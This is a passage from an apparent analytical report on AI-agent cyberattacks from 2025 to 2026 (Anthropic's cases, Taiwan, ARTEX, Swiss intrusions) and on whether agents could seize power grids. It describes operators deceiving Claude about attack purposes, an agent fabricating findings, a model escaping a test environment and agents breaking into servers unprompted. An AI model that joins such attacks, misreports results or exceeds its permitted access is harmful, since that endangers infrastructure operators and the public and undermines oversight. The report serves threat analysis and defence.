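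It is hard to tell how closely the criminal supervised the agent. In August, Anthropic wrote that the AI was making "both strategic and tactical decisions" about targets, methods and money. Three months later, when reporting a more autonomous case, it described people in the extortion case as "very much in the loop". Both statements could be true if the criminal usually accepted the agent's proposals, but Anthropic gives no figures on how often the criminal stepped in.

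### Espionage, September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the more autonomous case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the accounts as it found them. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

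The operators had built an attack framework around Claude Code, which divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of the agent. They deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. People kept four decisions for themselves:

- which organizations to attack
- whether to go from examining a target to breaking in
- whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network
- which data to take away and keep

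Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its requests. Two examples in the report suggest an even smaller human role once an attack was under way. In one, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If the agent's shortest times coincided with the person's shortest, and its longest with the person's longest, the person accounted for about 3% to 5% of the total working time.

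These percentages measure labor, not control. In those few minutes, the person also decided whether to break in at all, and could have stopped the attack there by withholding approval. On the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues, the operators were approvers, while someone who releases an agent and walks away is at most an observer.

Claude also made mistakes, which gave the operators a reason to keep checking its work. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models of late 2026 are much better at this kind of work, so it is probably less of an obstacle now.

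Outsiders had reason to be cautious about the account. Anthropic names no victims, gives no evidence for blaming China and lists none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could use to check its findings. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its report recommends AI for defense. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* notes that researchers pointed to the significant human work the "autonomous" campaign still required.

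Anthropic had a big advantage over most investigators because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. But Anthropic could see only what they did with Claude. If they also worked by hand or with other tools, the AI's share of the whole operation was lower than 80% to 90%.

### More attackers, winter 2025 to summer 2026

Other attackers soon worked in similar ways. According to Trend Micro, a group broke into six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026, with an AI agent helping at every stage from the first break-in onward. The group got the data it wanted from some of them. Trend Micro's account draws on leaked conversations.

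*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. The count includes a model that escaped from a test environment with no attacker involved, so fewer than seven were deliberate attacks. One deliberate attack was an extortion campaign against databases by an attacker that researchers call JADEPUFFER. When one step failed, the attacker's agent found the cause and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds, the kind of repair that makes long attacks more feasible.

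A lone operator, whom researchers place with moderate confidence in Zhuhai, China, had less success. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 that the operator's agent failed in its first attempts. The agent then looked for other known flaws by itself, surveyed ten families of products and switched to more valuable ones without being told to. Unit 42 considered the workflow a working autonomous attack capability, but the campaign had little impact. According to Tenable, the confirmed results, including data theft from three targets, came from attacks that the operator carried out manually.

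### Taiwan, July 2026

In the best-known case of 2026, which began on July 1 and lasted four days, somebody used a team of agents against Taiwan's government. The agents also targeted at least seven energy companies. Most of the details come from Dream, an Israeli security company that found an archive of the agents' working files online. The archive held 1,395 files, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

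Dream's analysis describes 12 waves of attack, with up to eight agents working at once. Starting from one government website, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Between attacks, the system searched public sources for methods that suited its target, a process labeled "Learning Cycles" in its files. The operator assembled the system from two free agent projects and open-weight models.

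Agents then moved on to government suppliers, a government email system, a nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. Tenable writes that the operation expanded to "reach" these organizations, which could suggest that the agents broke in. The passage CyberScoop quotes from Dream mentions only scanning, which means checking systems from outside for weaknesses. The campaign is evidence that an attacker's agents scanned energy companies, but not that they broke into one, let alone accessed the equipment that controls the power supply.

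Sources also disagree about how much the agents did alone. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous", and Tenable writes that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed this. But *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the ministry itself said the hackers had combined manual operations with attacks by AI agents. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still had to choose the target and set an objective.

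How broad the agents' goal was depends on who decided to include the energy companies. Tenable says that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors, without step-by-step direction. But it also quotes Kevin Surace, the head of another security company, who says that people selected the targets. If the agents added the energy companies themselves, this is the closest publicly known case to an agent with an open-ended goal. If the operator listed them in advance, the case is much like the 2025 espionage campaign. The archive might show which happened, but Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter.

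Nobody has firmly established who the operator was. The working files contained messages in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, rather than the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. Tenable thinks the operator is slightly more likely to be a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic volunteer than the state itself, and has not ruled out someone posing as Chinese. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* notes that the ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from.

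The ministry said that it detected the attack in July and that the affected agencies dealt with it. Its cybersecurity institute began issuing warnings on July 20, more than two weeks after the end of the campaign that Dream describes. An agent that can finish before anybody responds doesn't need to survive for months.

### ARTEX, from August 2026

Dream stressed that a system like the one in Taiwan takes a lot of careful adjustment. ARTEX, a free attack framework, includes much of that work. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer released it for authorized security testing, but criminals and state hackers soon adopted it.

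The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13, 2026 (reprinted in Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). The user describes an aim in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands for several specialized agents. After that it needs very little human involvement. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. The attackers' systems that investigators examined mostly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were cheap, capable and unlikely to refuse.

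The FBI dates the release of ARTEX to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The two dates may be only a few days apart. The FBI says ARTEX gained most of its following on a code-sharing site within ten weeks, and the developer withdrew it from that site on October 8, ten weeks after July 30. Copies were still circulating after the withdrawal.

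Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI says some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of a target to high-level access, but it doesn't say how many. In South Korea, attackers seeking money took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers started with a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack.

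Greig also describes Amazon's finding that groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more. The stolen keys covered the cost of the models, and neither Palisade's nor Toronto's experiment had tested whether a released agent could do that. However, each key belonged to somebody who could cancel it, so the operation had to keep finding new ones. People also ran the operation, although Amazon's security chief described such operations as needing "minimal human intervention".

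ARTEX's agents work fast, but they make so many attempts that they are likely to set off alarms. They succeed when they finish before defenders can react. This approach would work much better for a quick theft than for an attack in which an agent had to keep access to a power company's network for a month, because defenders would then have time to investigate.

The alert came out during a week of computer failures in the United States, including a Microsoft Outlook outage, banking problems and a nationwide halt to flights. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to them (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026).

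On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to attack frameworks in general. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks". (Under a presidential order, US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.) The announcement dates these attacks to October or earlier and says they hit several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

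The FBI gave investigators more information than Anthropic had in 2025. Its notice included 102 network addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure*). But the FBI did not identify the agencies under attack or the people responsible, and it announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Skinner also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure organizations. Neither agency said how many attacks there had been.

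### Switzerland, November 2026

The Swiss authorities did give figures, although these changed. On November 24, 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the first attacks by AI agents that it had confirmed. The agency's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* says the attacks affected companies and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, and that every attack the agency knew of had succeeded.

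Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a slightly different account. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were five confirmed cases and that the attackers got in four times. Three of the five targets were infrastructure operators, and two of those attacks succeeded. SRF did not explain why the two accounts differed. Schütz said there had been no major outages and that it was still unclear who was behind the attacks.

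We can't infer how often such attacks work from the fact that four of the five reported ones succeeded. The agency learns about an attack when a victim reports it, and an organization is far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The same agents may have tried hundreds of other Swiss organizations without getting into any of them.

According to the agency, the agents got in through weak passwords and publicly known flaws. When a defense blocked one method, they could switch to another. None of these methods is new. Tenable also found that the agents in the attacks it studied used familiar techniques, but worked faster and on more systems at once. Good passwords and prompt updates would have made an organization a much harder target.

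In Switzerland, critical infrastructure includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications, but the agency will not name the victims or say what they do. It says their IT systems were compromised. A utility's office computers are usually easier to break into than its control systems, and losing them need not affect the power or water supply.

### How the cases compare

The table rates the main cases on the three scales for breadth, unaided work and control. "Unknown" means no public account gives enough detail.

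| Case | Breadth of the goal | Work the agents did unaided | Control that people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, summer 2025 | Medium: one kind of crime, against any vulnerable organization | Much of it, including the choice of data and ransom | The criminal directed the operation |
| Espionage, September 2025 | Narrow: about 30 chosen organizations | 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Approval at each major stage |
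| Lone operator, reported July 2026 | Medium: vulnerable systems of certain kinds | Scanning and research; the confirmed thefts were manual | The operator took over for the main attacks |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Medium, and broader if the agents added the energy companies | Most, according to Dream; the ministry also found manual work | Some, but the amount is in dispute |
| ARTEX campaigns, from August 2026 | Varied, mostly unknown | Nearly all the technical work in some campaigns | Supervision in at least some cases |
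| Switzerland, November 2026 | Unknown | Finding flaws, choosing tools and planning the next step | Unknown |

Agents were already doing most of the technical work by September 2025, so the column for unaided work changes less than one might expect. The bigger change was in who could run such an attack. In 2025 a well-resourced group built its own framework, and by autumn 2026 the FBI was warning that people with minimal technical skill could download one.

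Attackers have kept more control over their agents than the software requires. ARTEX can work from a single instruction, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the December announcement, says that ARTEX's users still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. They have good reason to stay involved, because wherever the attackers' aims are public, they wanted money, data or access to more systems, and someone has to be there to collect these things.

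### Has anybody released an agent and walked away?

No attack since ChaosGPT is publicly known to have combined a harmful, open-ended goal with a deployer who stopped supervising the agent. The Taiwan campaign might have had a nearly open-ended goal, and some ARTEX users might have left their agents nearly unsupervised.

This finding is weaker than it looks, because investigators can rarely see what an attacker told an agent to do. A victim's records show what the agent did on the network. The signs that the FBI lists, such as very fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests, can reveal that an agent is at work, but not whether its deployer is still supervising it.

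The most detailed cases are those in which someone obtained the attackers' own records. Anthropic could read the requests because the attackers used its servers. Dream and Unit 42 found working files that the operators had exposed, and leaked conversations revealed the group in Mexico. A careful deployer who ran an open-weight model on private machines would leave far less evidence. The public record therefore over-represents attackers who used a monitored service or made a mistake. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers only operations involving Claude that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026.

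Attackers' motives are harder to judge when it is unclear who they are. A government that scans energy companies may be preparing for a possible war, while a criminal who does the same probably wants a ransom. Victims and governments also keep many incidents secret, sometimes to protect an investigation or avoid embarrassment.

The record up to December 2026 is fairly good evidence that no released agent has caused a disaster, but poor evidence that nobody has tried to cause one with an agent. A city-wide blackout would be hard to overlook, even if investigators took months to trace it to an agent. But if someone told an agent to black out a city and it spent three days failing to guess passwords, the attempt would look like any other unsuccessful attack.

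## Could an agent take control of a power grid?

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into the office computers of infrastructure companies and had made industrial equipment move in laboratories. Taking over a power grid and keeping control of it is much harder, and nobody is known to have done it, with or without AI. Human attackers spent months preparing the worst known cyberattacks on a grid, which cut power to part of a region or a city for a few hours.

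### How a grid works

Power stations feed electricity into high-voltage lines. Substations then lower the voltage and pass the electricity on to local networks. A grid can store only a little electricity, so its operators have to keep supply and demand almost equal at every moment. Staff in control rooms watch measurements from across the network, ask power stations for more or less output, and open or close switches at substations many miles away.

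Operational technology, or OT, refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Many of them are programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate a pump, valve or switch. Grids also have protective devices that disconnect a line or generator within a fraction of a second if the current or voltage becomes dangerous. They act locally, without waiting for the control room.

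A utility's office network carries email, billing and documents. An intruder there can read plans and steal passwords but can't cut power to a town. To do that, the intruder has to cross into the OT network, work out what each device does, send commands the equipment accepts, and deal with the protective devices and the staff. This is why the Swiss intrusions of November 2026 could succeed without causing a major outage.

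The first of these steps is sometimes easy. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes industrial sites where internet-facing equipment is so close to the production network that attackers meet little resistance. The later steps depend on knowledge of the particular site. According to the same article, several state-aligned groups spent 2025 copying configuration and alarm files to learn how the physical processes worked.

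Divided ownership is another obstacle. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, and no single control room runs the whole country's supply. An agent that took over one company's controls would control only part of a grid, and neighboring companies could disconnect that part.

### Four outcomes

An instruction to "take control of the grid" could end in four quite different ways.

| Outcome | What the attacker achieves | Closest real case | Effect |
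|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Access to a utility's computers while the power stays on | Volt Typhoon in the United States, made public in 2023 | No known outage |
| Local disruption | A plant, town or district loses service | Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours |
| Wide blackout | Much of a country loses power | Spain and Portugal, April 2025, an accident | Nearly 60 million people affected; about 16 hours to restore the main grid |
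| Lasting control | The attacker decides who gets power, and the operators can't take the system back | None | None |

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. It spent more than 300 days inside one small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. The effort seems to have continued, as CIO Influence reports that the industrial security company Dragos has since identified another group linked to Volt Typhoon's operations.

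Outsiders can't tell whether Volt Typhoon could have caused a blackout. Its record shows that intruders can stay in utilities' networks for years, and that they may have a reason not to act, since a state can wait for a war. An unsupervised agent would have to judge for itself when to act.

The two attacks on Ukraine went further. In 2015 the attackers got into the office networks of regional electricity companies and spent at least six months there before cutting the power on December 23. Crews drove to the substations and switched the supply back on by hand. The lost electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily use, though the companies needed months to fully restore their automatic controls.

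A year later, attackers cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. This time software sent the switching commands by itself, but people had chosen the substation and designed the software for it. Analysts later concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to damage equipment. The US indictment of Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya covers both attacks, so these were the work of a well-funded state that had months to prepare. AI could shorten that preparation. It's less clear that AI would have made the outages last longer, because their length depended mostly on how quickly crews could reach the switches.

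On December 29, 2025, attackers hit about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. They damaged equipment and cut the operators' remote connection to the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity and nobody lost heat. Investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. Dragos blames a group it calls ELECTRUM and, according to SecurityBrief US, sees the attack as a shift from targeting the main transmission network to targeting the smaller, scattered parts of the grid. There are far more of these sites, but each matters much less, and losing contact with about 30 of them in one day did not cause a blackout.

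### What a wide blackout takes

The best guide to a wide blackout is the accidental one that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. At 12:33, the voltage in the Spanish grid rose out of control. Generators disconnected automatically to avoid damage, which made the problem worse, and within five seconds Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of supply, roughly 60% of what it was using. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

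The Iberian blackout shows that a modern grid can collapse across two countries in seconds, too fast for anybody in a control room to prevent it. An attacker therefore wouldn't have to switch off every town separately. But the collapse depended on the state of the grid that day, which no outsider controlled and the operators had misjudged. An agent could cause a disturbance of the same size on another day and produce only a local outage.

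The protective devices let the outage spread, but they also saved the generators and transformers, as they were designed to. Portugal therefore had its supply back by about midnight, and Spain had its main grid back by 4 a.m. An attack that wrecked large transformers would be much worse, since replacing one can take more than a year. An attack that cut the power and disabled the operators' computers at the same time would also slow the recovery. Attackers tried this in Ukraine in 2015, and the power was still back within hours, but Ukraine had older equipment and plenty of staff who knew how to operate it by hand.

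### Why lasting control is different

An agent that shut the operators out of their systems would then have to run the grid. It would have to constantly balance supply and demand and respond to broken lines and failed generators, and it would still need people to deliver fuel and make repairs. If it failed, the grid would collapse and the agent would have nothing left to control. Any copies of the agent running in the affected area would then depend on backup generators.

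The grid's operators could disconnect the control network and send people to the substations, and the agent could not physically stop them. It might slow them down by interfering with their communications, but it would have to keep succeeding at this every day.

A more realistic danger is an agent that keeps hidden access to several utilities and causes a new outage each time the last one ends. People would lose confidence in the supply, and a state might pay or make concessions to stop it. Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, this could count as persistent without being very severe. But each outage would give investigators more evidence about how the agent got in, so it would probably lose access long before it ran out of equipment to switch off.

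### Can AI models plan an attack on industrial systems?

An attacker needs to know how industrial equipment works, and for a long time few hackers did. In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published a study of how much of that knowledge AI models have. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten unnamed models. In 2,520 of these tests, the model was given an objective and information about a possible target, and had to construct a complete attack plan.

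| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The best three | Roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models' results vary surprisingly widely. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, did better than three that Frenos classed as frontier models. Those three may have less knowledge of industrial systems, or they may have refused some of the requests. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't repeat the comparison or tell which explanation is right.

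The 36.2% figure matters most for a deliberate release, because a careful deployer would probably use an open-weight model. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, one that matches the best three should be available by around spring 2027. Frenos also used a fairly simple harness. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a more capable harness could have given the models "more of an edge".

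However, the study tested only planning. No model had to break into anything, and nobody was defending the targets. The researchers chose the objective and gave the models the kind of information that attackers in Ukraine spent months collecting. Frenos sells security to the companies that such a study is likely to frighten, which is a reason to want independent tests before relying on the exact percentages.

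### From plans to machinery

In other tests, agents did carry out attacks. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor, put AI agents into an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromise at the outer edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way around systems they hadn't seen before, tried other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

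This is stronger evidence than the Frenos study, because it suggests that agents can work out an unfamiliar system without being given a description of it. It also suggests fast progress. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that in May, Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated industrial attack, which has just seven steps, in only three of ten attempts. But the two tests used different systems, so some of the improvement may come from easier objectives. Booz Allen, too, sells security services. A laboratory is also far smaller than a grid, where moving one piece of equipment may have no effect that customers notice.

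Industrial sites use many kinds of controller, so an exploit written for one often fails on another. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit for one controller to work on another in a test environment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Claude helped them confirm that the second device had the same flaw and then build a working attack. They still thought significant hurdles remained before AI could do this without human guidance.

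Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The researchers were looking for weaknesses to fix, and using Claude made the work far faster. Anthropic acknowledges that AI could also increase the number of attackers able to attack such plants.

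### The water utility that an AI agent noticed

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility and told Claude to explore it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude found a server linking the office network to the industrial equipment. Nobody had given Claude any information about industrial systems, but it recognized what the server was for and judged it an important target.

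According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the attackers had never targeted operational technology before. Without AI, they might have overlooked the server. They still failed to get into the control systems. The model had enough general knowledge to recognize a valuable target, but getting in also depended on how well this utility had protected that one connection.

The attackers in this case had asked for a survey of the network, and the model itself picked out the route toward the water supply. An agent given a sufficiently open-ended goal could go after physical equipment even if its deployer had only been thinking of data.

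### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2026

In July 2026, hackers disrupted water systems across the United States in a coordinated attack that led some utilities to take their systems offline and work manually, according to Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026). *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that more than 30 community systems were targeted in Minnesota alone. In late August, CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

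The effects were local and mostly short. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so some towns told residents to boil their water, but officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. The harm at each site depended partly on whether the controller operated equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could take over manually. CISA reported that attackers had locked some operators out of their controllers and that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

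These attacks didn't need AI, and CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) noted in mid-August that there was no evidence the attackers had used it. Most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were open to the internet and had weak or default passwords.

Two days later, on August 19, five US agencies issued a joint warning about AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers (NSA, 2026). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who used AI to write attack scripts and disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools.

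The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing methods to prepare for later disruption. The agencies did not report any outage caused by the scripts. In their account, human attackers used AI as a programming assistant, and nothing suggests that an agent chose its own targets.

The August warning doesn't prove that AI was behind the July attacks. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) comes close to suggesting it does, describing the scripts as aimed at a kind of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. But the controller models that the FBI named in July are different from those in the August warning. The same people may have been responsible for both the attacks and the scripts, and they may have used AI in July as well, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

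Sabin's article also covers a British power plant that shut down for four days after a break-in, which The Telegraph blamed on hackers backed by Iran. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider electricity supply. Grids have spare capacity because power plants often stop unexpectedly, and losing a plant to hackers affects the rest of the network much as losing one to a broken turbine does.

In the most damaging case of the year, somebody changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France on October 11 and 12, causing fires and destroying food worth tens of millions of euros. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The security company Recorded Future found that a group probably belonging to the same unit now runs AI tools on its own servers, after previously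 relying on chatbot accounts that a provider could close. Recorded Future has not linked those servers to the French attack, so here too the role of AI is unproven.

The disruption at each shop was local, but 700 shops in two days added up to a national event. Shops that buy the same equipment and connect it in the same way can all be disrupted by the same attack. An agent that copied one working attack to hundreds of small sites could do a lot of damage without understanding how a national grid works.

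### What AI changes

Obscurity used to give industrial systems some protection. The effort of learning to attack them often deterred hackers, as Alspach (2026) explains in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. An attacker might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals first. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says this knowledge is now available on demand. CBINEWS, which quotes him, expects this to help groups one level below the best state hackers.

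The security company Kaspersky warns that industrial firms are taking their technical problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the technical knowledge that accumulates there (Help Net Security, *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, 2026). That depends on whether developers train new models on these conversations, but a model can learn a great deal from published manuals anyway.

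Thomas of Frenos points out that a model doesn't need to eat or sleep, so it can spend weeks mapping a network slowly enough to avoid attention. This would remove one of the main difficulties of the attacks on Ukraine, which was the time people had to spend on them. The attackers that the FBI described in November instead used agents to make many fast attempts that were easy to notice. A slow attack would also require an agent to stay on task for weeks, and earlier models did this badly even when running a vending machine.

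Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. An agent that misunderstood a water plant, for example, might stop the pumps by accident. This makes local disruption more likely than a count of successful attacks would suggest. Accidents like this wouldn't much help an agent that wants a wide blackout or lasting control, because an early one would alert the staff.

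### What still stands in the way

Differences between utilities are an obstacle to a wide attack. Two companies may use different equipment, and even if they use the same equipment, they will have connected it differently. An agent has to learn inside each network which switch feeds which hospital, and every additional company is another chance to make a mistake or get caught. Forescout's experiment suggests that AI will make differences in equipment easier to overcome. Differences in layout are harder, although the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory coped with an unfamiliar system quickly.

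Physical protections limit what a false command can do. Many devices are built not to exceed a safe temperature or pressure, whatever command they receive, and some safety systems work separately from the main controls. These protections aren't perfect: the French refrigerators caught fire, and the August warning lists interference with safety systems as a possible effect of an attack. Utilities could also weaken these protections by adding AI to their own control systems. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that the AI may bypass safety processes.

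Manual operation has ended or limited nearly every attack described here, but operators may not be able to sustain it for long enough. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power within hours, but the companies spent months without fully working automatic controls. Two days would be too short against an agent that kept coming back, or one that damaged the controllers at many sites at once. Balancing a national grid by telephone is also far harder than running a small water utility's pumps by hand.

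Someone who only wants to cut the power has easier options than AI. In early September 2026, saboteurs physically attacked two substations in Germany within hours of each other. According to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), the first attack, in Brandenburg, briefly shut down one generating unit. The second, near Cologne, disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, about as much as four large nuclear reactors. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers or established whether the attacks were connected.

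The wider supply stayed stable despite the loss of that much generating capacity, which gives some idea of how much an agent would have to do to cause a wide blackout. No publicly known AI agent has taken anything like that much capacity offline.

The saboteurs also had to be at the site, where they could have been seen, hurt or arrested, and they could attack only one place at a time. Someone who releases an agent can be in another country and can try to attack hundreds of utilities for little more than the price of the computing. An agent is therefore a poor choice for disabling a particular substation tonight, but it suits someone who doesn't care which utility fails, or when. The most likely victims of such a person are small, badly protected utilities.

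## Is deliberate misuse nearer than spontaneous misalignment?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's servers although nobody had told them to attack it. Around the same time, criminals and state hackers were using agents to break into networks. Both kinds of harm already exist, but neither is known to have caused a catastrophe. Misuse looks more likely than misalignment to cause the first catastrophe, but mostly through attackers who keep supervising their agents. It is much less clear whether an agent that somebody releases and leaves alone would cause one before a spontaneously misaligned agent does.

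### Three meanings of "nearer"

Someone who calls one threat nearer than the other may be answering any of three questions:

- Which happens first at all?
- Which is first to cause a catastrophe?
- Which carries more expected harm over the next few years?

Past events mostly settle whether misuse or misalignment came first, but the answer depends on which cases count. Somebody gave ChaosGPT a harmful goal in April 2023, and a criminal used an agent to extort money from real organizations in the summer of 2025. Unwanted behavior is older if trivial cases are included. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. If only break-ins at outside organizations count, misuse seems to have come first, because the earliest unprompted break-in Anthropic has found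 in its records dates from January 2026.

Answering the second question requires a threshold for "catastrophe". One option is $1.4 billion, the upper limit of Stix and colleagues' mildest category. Suppose misuse has a small chance *m* of causing such an event in any year, and misalignment has a small chance *a*. If these chances stay constant, the chance that misuse causes one first is roughly *m* / (*m* + *a*). With invented values of 2% for misuse and 0.1% for misalignment, that chance is about 95%.

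The third question also depends on how bad each catastrophe would be. Suppose the misuse catastrophe costs $10 billion, like NotPetya, and the misalignment catastrophe costs $5 trillion. The expected harm per year is then:

- misuse: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million
- misalignment: 0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion

In this example, misuse will almost certainly come first, but misalignment has 25 times the expected harm. If the yearly chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected harm falls to $50 million and misuse is the bigger worry. Nobody can measure chances that small, so people who agree about what has happened so far can still disagree about which threat deserves more attention.

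### Why misuse might come first

A malicious person supplies the intent and the model only has to follow instructions, so nothing has to go wrong with the model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes this view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an article about the incidents of summer 2026. She thinks the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

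OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton said in August that attackers will soon "intentionally deploy, optimize, weaponize" groups of agents like those that had just escaped from OpenAI's own tests, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, worries about foreign adversaries and the criminals around them. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* quotes his estimate that the United States may have only nine to 12 months to protect its critical infrastructure from AI-powered attacks.

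A person can also make up for what the model lacks. A model that is good at breaking into networks but bad at choosing targets is still useful to a criminal who chooses them. A misaligned agent would have to plan, hide and recover from its mistakes alone. Misuse can therefore do serious damage with weaker models, as it did in the ARTEX campaigns and the Swiss break-ins.

However, this argument applies to attackers who stay involved. Someone who releases an agent and walks away gives up the advantage of human judgment, so the agent needs much the same abilities as a misaligned one. The remaining difference is that a deployer can simply ask for harmful behavior, which a misaligned agent has to develop by accident.

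Yum (2024) argues in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* that a system that reliably pursues a destructive goal would almost always be dangerous, while misaligned systems often only produce nonsense, as one program did when it failed to write proper Christmas carols. The comparison is a little unfair, because Yum's harmless examples come from weak systems. ChaosGPT was also weak, and it did no harm either, even though its programmer gave it the worst goals they could think of.

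### Why misalignment might come first

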